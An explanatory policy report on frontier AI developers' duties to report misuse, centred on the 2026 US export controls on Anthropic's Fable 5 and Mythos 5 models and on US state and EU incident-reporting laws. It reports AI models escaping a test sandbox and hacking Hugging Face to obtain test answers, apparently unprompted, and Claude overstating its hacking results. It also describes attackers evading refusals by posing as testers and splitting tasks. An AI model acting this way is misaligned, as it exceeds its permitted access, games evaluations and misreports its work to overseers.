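# Frontier AI developers' obligations to report misuse and to contribute to release standards

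## What was promised in June 2026, and what do the terms mean?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws define them by how much computing power they use in training and how much revenue they earn. Governments increasingly want these companies to report anyone who uses a model to do harm and to help write the standards a model should meet before release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. Eighteen days later, it withdrew the controls and recorded that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on release standards.

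Misuse, or malicious use, means that a person or group uses a model to cause harm or commit a crime, such as by getting a chatbot to write ransomware. In a malfunction, the harm comes from the model's own faulty behavior, whether or not any user meant harm, as when a model acts outside the sealed computing environment its developer assigned to it. In September 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) pressed Anthropic for a count of such cases among the models it runs internally. The June promises mostly concern misuse, though one is worded loosely enough to cover malfunction too.

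A release standard is an agreed rule or test that a model and its safeguards should meet before the developer makes the model available. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the companies hoped that if they met a set of "voluntary standards" on cybersecurity, they could reasonably expect the government not to object to a launch. No such standard existed in June, so the companies and the government had no agreed rule or test to refer to when they disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough.

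### From release to withdrawal of the controls

In April, Anthropic shared a first Mythos model with a limited group of companies, warning that the model's skill at finding holes in software made it too risky to distribute widely. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access by early June, all through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only cyber defense program. On June 9, the company released two successors built on one underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, which had many more, to the public.

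The safeguard later at issue was the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block a wide range of requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

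A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a class of dangerous behaviors. The company said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

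*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the launch date several times and the government had not objected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing of Fable had raised no significant concerns. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its primary cloud provider. At least five other companies also called.

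There are conflicting accounts of the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a specific company now needs an export license. Without one, Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the country. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, three days after Fable 5 became public.

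Talks went on almost daily for two weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, handled some of the technical meetings. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging work. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." If that is right, CAISI had no major objection to the safeguards that were in place when the department acted.

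On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, lifting the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 stayed blocked. The letter, quoted in part in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), already recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, without explaining what that meant. The passages reporters quoted do not mention malicious activity.

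That promise appeared four days later, on June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a second letter to Brown. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organizations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick's stated reason on June 12 was officials' fear that the models could be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter. He gave Anthropic no specifics.

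In the press, officials talked much more about Anthropic's attitude. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had brushed off the warning and so destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that chief executive Dario Amodei had said the jailbreak posed no serious risk and had refused to fix it. A source close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

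*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. But the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign customer with alleged Communist Party ties, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat. These reasons can all be true, since a jailbroken Fable and a carelessly shared Mythos raise the same fear, that a foreign intelligence service would get an excellent hacking tool.

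Anthropic and administration officials disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had obtained. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. In Anthropic's later tests, several models weaker than Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon report also contained one demonstration of how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tried could produce, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak had opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

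Anthropic has the stronger case on that factual point. It named the models and gave the results, and Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter. The officials asserted their position without giving evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the action rested on "our evaluation of the risks," as S&P Global (2026) reported, and referred questions about the analysis to CAISI. Still, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and being right about one jailbreak does not answer the complaint that it was slow to take a warning seriously. The promises of June 30 address that complaint by covering how the company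 will behave when something goes wrong. They do not set a technical level that a safeguard must reach.

### The letter beside the post

The public knows the June 30 letter through quotation. Reuters saw a copy, and The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes the sentence in which Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. The law firm Spencer Fane quoted the closing paragraph in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) and noted in mid-July that the specific terms remained undisclosed. On the same day as the letter, Anthropic published four commitments of its own, which only roughly match the three Lutnick listed.

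| Subject | Lutnick's June 30 letter | Anthropic's post of June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Anthropic will "proactively detect and address" risks associated with the models | Government partners get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before broad release |
| Misuse | Anthropic will inform the US government of "any malicious activity" | When it identifies "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns," Anthropic will investigate, triage and notify "appropriate government counterparts"; it will also share new safeguards and send its threat reports ahead of publication |
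| Standards | Anthropic will work "diligently" on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models | Anthropic will work with government and industry peers toward a "shared, voluntary" security and evaluation standard |
| Research | No counterpart in the quoted text | Dedicated teams, computing power for government testing, and help from its safety staff |

The widest gap is in the row on misuse, where "any" sets no minimum threshold. If one customer asks Claude to polish a phishing email, that is malicious activity, and on a literal reading it should be reported to the government. In Anthropic's version, the jailbreak must be significant, the misuse must form a pattern, and staff triage the case before anyone sends a notice. The phishing email would almost certainly not be reported under those conditions.

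In one respect, though, Anthropic promised more than Lutnick recorded. Its second commitment covers serious jailbreaks found by well-meaning researchers, whose findings the company set up a program to collect. The letter would cover such a flaw only as a security risk, and it requires Anthropic to detect and address those risks but doesn't mention telling anyone about them.

Read literally, the phrase "protocols and standards and releases" gives the government a part in individual launches as well as in the general rules. It could be clumsy drafting for "standards for releases," but Lutnick used the same three nouns on June 26. One administration official took the literal view in June, telling Axios that anything at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration. Anthropic's wording points to a common industry standard that each company chooses to meet. That is closer to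 the June 2 executive order, under which developers share models with the government voluntarily. The scope also grew between the two letters, from the two models in dispute to "future models," and the quoted text gives no end date.

Anthropic does support mandatory incident reporting. Its policy framework of the same month, Anthropic (2026), calls on governments to make frontier developers disclose incidents on an ongoing basis, and its June 30 post asks for "strong regulation" with rules that apply equally to every developer. The company also described its four commitments as partly a continuation of existing work, so they do not show exactly what the government extracted. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the license requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments." He presumably meant the commitments he had listed, which are vaguer than Anthropic's four.

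### What the wording leaves open

No one has publicly defined "malicious". Read literally, the word covers petty fraud, harassment and failed attempts at misuse using any Anthropic product. A reading based on the reason for the controls would cover little beyond foreign intelligence services and serious hacking. Blocked requests don't help settle which reading is right, because Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that it believes are innocent. If a developer reported every blocked request, most of the reports would be about programmers doing ordinary work.

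It is just as unclear who would receive the reports. Lutnick wrote "the US government," and Anthropic wrote of appropriate counterparts. In describing its work on the June 2 order, Anthropic listed the White House's cyber and science-policy offices, the Treasury, Commerce (including CAISI), and "relevant national security agencies." CAISI has the closest technical relationship with Anthropic, but it tests models, and a report about a dangerous customer should go to someone who can open an investigation. No police body is on the list, unless "relevant national security agencies" includes the FBI.

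Neither text sets a deadline. Anthropic promised to act "quickly" and, for the most severe jailbreaks, to begin countermeasures immediately after confirming their severity. This promise covers fixing a flaw but doesn't specify when Anthropic will tell the government about it. Triage also takes time, and on June 12 officials thought 90 minutes was enough for a company to withdraw its best model. They might see a notice that Anthropic considers prompt as the same slowness they complained of in June.

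The quoted text of the letter sets no limit on what a notice can include about a customer. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 to study and stop jailbreaks, so it will often have the conversations behind a suspicious case. It could send the government a description of the method with all identities removed, or the person's name, account history and the full text of what they typed. "Misuse patterns" and advance copies of threat reports suggest the anonymous description, but "any malicious activity" fits the fuller disclosure at least as well.

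Lutnick seems to be the one checking compliance so far. Spencer Fane found that the letter sets no criteria for bringing the controls back and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In a September interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), the secretary said, "They've done what we asked." Outsiders cannot test that statement, because the detailed terms are not public and they could not distinguish a company that searched and found nothing to report from one that had not searched.

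## How do developers detect malicious use?

A developer can report to the government only the misuse it finds. Nobody could read every conversation with a popular model, so software searches them first and people review what it flags. Both the software and the reviewers make mistakes, and some misuse never passes through the developer's systems.

### From flag to report

Developers first search for malicious use with automated tools. Those listed in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) include safety classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. The tools examine both what users write and how they behave.

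Some classifiers, such as Fable 5's, block answers during the conversation. Anthropic also looks for patterns in usage afterward, which can expose a user whose individual requests all look innocent. One user in Moscow asked Claude for price-quote emails, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that the user was trying to get European goods to Russian defense customers despite trade controls. Investigators can also start from who the users are rather than what they wrote. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

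When one account looks suspicious, developers look for others that belong to the same people. In one case, about 70 seemingly independent news websites shared hosting, and Anthropic traced them all to one account at a French advertising agency. Anthropic tries to identify the organization behind a set of accounts before acting, because someone who loses a single account can easily open another.

People then review what the software has flagged. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. A few cases go on to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." This escalation threshold,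 the level of evidence and danger at which a developer passes a case to the authorities, drew heavy criticism after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

OpenAI wrote that threshold with violence in mind. At Anthropic, a threat intelligence team investigates hacking, espionage and propaganda, and it may warn victims and other companies as well as governments. Some of its cases begin with information from outsiders. For example, Anthropic first learned of an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project that tracks the Wagner mercenary group. A few cases end with a public report.

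### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described one investigation from start to finish. The company found that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organizations around the world, and it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

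The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also cut the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless, so Claude did not see what the tasks added up to. This worked for a while. According to Anthropic, it was the sustained nature of the attack that eventually triggered detection, in mid-September 2025. At its peak the group's software was sending thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could have matched. (Anthropic at first published a figure of thousands per second and corrected it the next day.)

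Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and using Claude to analyze the data. It found roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers had broken into a handful of them.

Claude's records did not reliably show which organizations had been broken into. During the attack, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. An investigator who trusted the transcripts could have told an organization about a break-in that never happened.

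Anthropic notified affected organizations "as appropriate," along with industry partners and "relevant authorities." It published its account on November 13, about two months after it first noticed the activity. It said it was coordinating with the authorities during the ten days, but did not name them or say when it told them. If a developer has promised to inform the government, whether it does so on the first day or the tenth could matter a great deal when, as in this case, hackers are inside some of the affected networks.

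### What the companies publish

Anthropic's latest threat report, from September 2026, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from hacking and fraud to biological research and weapons. The company chose notable cases, so they aren't a sample of ordinary misuse. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and came back within hours to ask why the test had failed.

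Nearly all of this misuse involved weaker models than the two at the center of the June dispute. Anthropic found only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos-class models. It was illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. If the promise to report malicious activity covers only those two models, there may have been very little to report so far.

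It is also hard to tell how often the government heard about the cases. Anthropic wrote that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry "where appropriate." It recorded telling government authorities about an Iranian user who compiled information for targeting US naval forces. In the case of a Chinese defense researcher whose targeting software included a scenario with 12 sites in Taiwan, it recorded bans and new safeguards but did not mention notifying anyone. It may well have done so, but its general statement is too broad to show whether it did.

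OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. In August 2026 it banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia, as described in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described how an inquiry into some AI-written social media posts led to a much larger operation built around a supposed expert institute in Israel.

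OpenAI's report of October 8, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers one Russian and one Iranian propaganda operation. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create propaganda with it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI shared information on both operations with the relevant authorities.

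Google can also see attacks from the victims' side through Mandiant, its business that helps organizations after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on Mandiant's work, the group's own research, and misuse of Google's Gemini models. Alongside the report, Google announced the first case it had found of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way to attack a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believed AI had helped develop. Google's newer tracker, listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini.

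In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage group tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to steal guests' data and infect their devices. Anthropic noted that Microsoft Threat Intelligence had published a report on the same method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic was able to add how the group had used Claude to build and run its tools.

These reports describe individual cases, and only a few published figures show how common misuse is. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024. The total covers every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where the company does not offer it. Serious cases are far rarer. For a study of hacking, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse over a year.

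Bans are sometimes mistaken. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed its decision in 42,000 cases, about one in ten. Most banned users never appealed, so this rate doesn't show how many bans were wrong overall.

The only large figures for reports to an outside body concern child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such material, and OpenAI sent 126,597, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Neither company's transparency page includes the number of users the company reported to the authorities over hacking, weapons or planned violence. The 28 emergency requests OpenAI lists came from government agencies asking it for data.

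### Why most flags are wrong

Serious misuse is so rare that even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people have one billion conversations with a model, and 1,000 of them are seriously malicious. A classifier catches 90 percent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. A second review then keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones.

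| Stage | Malicious conversations | Harmless conversations | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Kept by the second review | 810 | about 10,000 | 7.5% |

The classifier is 900 times more likely to flag a malicious conversation than a harmless one (90 percent divided by 0.1 percent). But there were a million harmless conversations for every malicious one, so it produces about 1,100 false flags for each true one. The second review is 90 times more likely to keep a true flag than a false one, which leaves about twelve false flags for each true one.

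A third review as good as the second would leave 729 malicious conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so 88 percent of what remained would be malicious. By then the process would have missed 271 of the original 1,000 malicious conversations. These figures optimistically assume that each review makes its mistakes independently. The classifier and the human reviewer can both mistake a professional testing a client's network for a criminal, and for the same reasons.

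Real classifiers can flag much more than 0.1 percent. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5 switches users to the weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions. At 5 percent, a billion sessions would produce 50 million blocks. These classifiers are deliberately overcautious, so a block is much weaker evidence against a user than a flag in the example.

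Anthropic therefore cannot sensibly carry out a promise to report "any malicious activity" by passing on flags. In the example, the government would receive a million reports, nearly all about people who had done nothing wrong. If Anthropic sent only the cases that survived the second review, about twelve in thirteen would still be false. Fully investigating each case would make the reports more accurate but slower. None of these approaches would report all malicious activity, because the classifier alone misses 100 of the 1,000.

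Suppose "malicious" is defined more broadly, to include petty fraud and harassment, so that one conversation in a thousand counts. Almost half of the same classifier's flags would then be correct, because there would be far more misuse to find. But it would raise 1.9 million flags, about 900,000 of them correct, and it is hard to imagine an agency that could act on so many.

Bulk reporting is more practical when detection requires little judgment. Of Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports, 12,614 came from hash-matching, which flags files that correspond to images already identified as illegal. No comparable list of known conversations exists for hacking or weapons research, and the same request to find a flaw in a program can come from its owner or from a thief.

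For those kinds of misuse, the promise is best read as requiring Anthropic to report what its investigators have confirmed. This is close to the company's wording, but it makes the number of reports depend on how many investigators the company pays for. A developer that barely looked for misuse would still keep such a promise while reporting almost nothing.

### What a developer cannot see

These methods work only when the conversation reaches the developer. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on private machines, where its developer can't see how it is used. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario used Claude but had also connected the targeting software to a model on an internal network, so Anthropic could observe only part of the work.

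Other conversations reach the developer, but it does not keep the prompts and answers because the business customer has a zero data retention agreement. Classifiers can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators cannot search past conversations for patterns. Anthropic found a platform that used a service with zero data retention to hide the work of virologists in countries where Claude is not available. One of the virologists wanted help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

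Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 narrowed this gap by overriding earlier agreements of that kind. Business customers objected, and the company dropped the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes a replacement that stores the data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Under the new system, an investigator would presumably need the customer's help to read a suspicious conversation. Privacy law also limits what a developer may monitor and keep.

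Many businesses use Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, which puts another company between the developer and the user. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, shows that customers could not use Fable 5 under the default data setting and had to allow Amazon to share data with the model's provider first. This suggests that the developer does not receive conversations under the default setting. Anthropic applies its special rules for its most capable models on every platform, but its older models can also be used to do harm, as the September cases show.

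A developer may also see a whole conversation without knowing who the user is. Resellers buy access and pass it on, so one account can hide many people. Anthropic found an account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a research proposal on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. One French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign against European political parties for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. If Anthropic had immediately reported the account holders, it would have named the victims of the theft.

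A user can divide a project so that no one sees enough of it to be alarmed. Sometimes all the pieces go to one developer. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user building spyware, but Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the work into small tasks across several sessions.

Investigators can reconstruct a malicious operation that was split into separate tasks if they have the records. They cannot do so when the tasks went to different companies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has seen this increasingly often. A Chinese studio used several models to run more than 20 dating apps. Claude played thousands of invented people, another company's model suggested replies for the paid workers who posed alongside them, and an image model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like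 those of an ordinary companion app. At least 25,000 people talked to the fake profiles in two weeks.

Developers can fill this gap only by sharing information with each other. Anthropic told the other AI companies involved in the dating scheme what it had found. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also have a standing agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the agreement in November 2025 and found that the details of how companies were using it were unclear.

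## Which AI laws already require reports, and do they cover misuse?

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. The state laws cover almost none of the misuse that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their threat reports. The EU rules cover much more, but usually require a report only after the misuse has done serious harm.

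Federal law has no equivalent. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, although members of Congress have introduced bills. More general laws apply to hacking. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. But these duties fall on the company that suffers the breach. If a criminal uses Claude to steal a hospital's records, the hospital has to tell its patients, but these laws don't require Anthropic to tell anyone.

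### The four sets of rules

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The three laws share most of their wording. They apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these developers must report incidents, but only "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, can be fined for not reporting them.

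Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that this duty applies to any company that has used at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

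Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and must show by other means that it complies.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
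| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, usually 10^25 operations or more |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
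| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | The same | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law; the state may pass reports to the federal government | Exempt; the office may pass reports to other government bodies | Exempt; the state may pass reports to the federal government | EU may share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements |
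| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | The same as New York | Fines |

The deadlines also start at different moments. SB 53's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). RAISE's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the second test. A developer in California could spend weeks deciding whether it has discovered an incident, while in New York and Illinois the deadline would already be running if the developer knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred.

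### What counts as an incident

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, which also appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this "results in death or bodily injury."
- There is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
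- The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury."
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

Most misuse could qualify only under the second kind, which depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk." This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading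 the control of its developer or user.

A developer would therefore have to report that a user had made a nerve agent with a model's expert help and killed 60 people, but not that it had caught the same user halfway through the work. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) objects that the government learns little it does not already know if a report is due only after a disaster.

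In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions," including hacking and biological attacks. But the definition they enacted covers malicious use only when it causes harm on the scale of a disaster.

The EU defines a serious incident much more broadly. The AI Act, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), describes one as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists these as death (a single death is enough), serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment.

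Misuse less obviously counts as an "incident," because a model that helps a criminal write ransomware may be working exactly as the user wants, without malfunctioning. Still, the definition lists "incident" as an alternative to "malfunctioning," and the code was plainly written with attacks by people in mind. The text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu includes "cyberattacks" among the serious cybersecurity breaches that signatories must report. The final report must also describe any "circumventions" of the model's safeguards, which would include a jailbreak. Signatories must also check police and media reports for incidents they have missed.

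The wider reading is therefore the better one, but it rests largely on a voluntary code, so a company that has not signed the code could argue for a narrower reading. The Commission's draft guidance does not settle the matter, because it addresses a separate duty for high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes Article 55.

### Four cases

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU, under the code |
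|---|---|---|
| A user plans a shooting | No report | No report of a plan alone; 10 days if someone dies and the model's involvement led to the death |
| A criminal group uses a model for extortion | Report only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and the harm was catastrophic | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
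| A state-linked group uses a model for espionage | The same as for extortion | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A model in testing breaks into an outside system | Unclear | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act applies to models in testing |

If a user asked a chatbot how to carry out a shooting and then did it, the shooting would not be a critical safety incident under the state laws, even if more than 50 people died. A gun is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the model would not have committed the murder by itself. The 24-hour rule applies only when a critical safety incident poses the danger, so it would not cover this case, although it looks as if legislators wrote it for such situations. The state laws therefore let developers set their own threshold for calling the police. In the EU, the code's deadline starts only after someone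 has died or suffered serious harm.

Extortion is one of the crimes that the state laws name, but only when a model commits it without meaningful human oversight. A gang that picks the victims, sets the ransom and collects the money is supervising the model. A developer is therefore less likely to have to report an attack the more closely human criminals direct it. The oversight condition makes some sense in a law about AI running out of control, but it excludes most people who misuse AI.

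The same condition probably excludes the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in September 2025, because the hackers gave Claude its tasks. Even if Claude had acted alone, the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion. The state laws count intangible property, so stolen trade secrets could contribute to that total, but a fall in the victim's share price could not.

Under the code, a signatory has five days to submit a first report after learning that its model was involved in a serious breach. Anthropic's investigation of the campaign took ten days. If the five-day limit had applied, the first report could have been due while investigators were still banning accounts and identifying victims. The drafters allowed for incomplete first reports, which need to include only what the company knows and a note of what is missing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting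 under the EU AI Act*. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

Much of the misuse in the companies' own reports would fall outside both systems. The cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, which the state laws would not cover unless the rocket carried one of the listed kinds of weapon. A failed test launch that hurt nobody would not meet the EU definition either. Fraud might count as serious harm to property in the EU, but it is unclear how much money the victims would have to lose. Anthropic's June promise to report "any malicious activity" is far broader than any of these laws, even on the company's narrower reading.

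### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested the state definition in a way that misuse rarely does. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

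OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities. It had turned off the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests and put the models in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without anyone telling them to.

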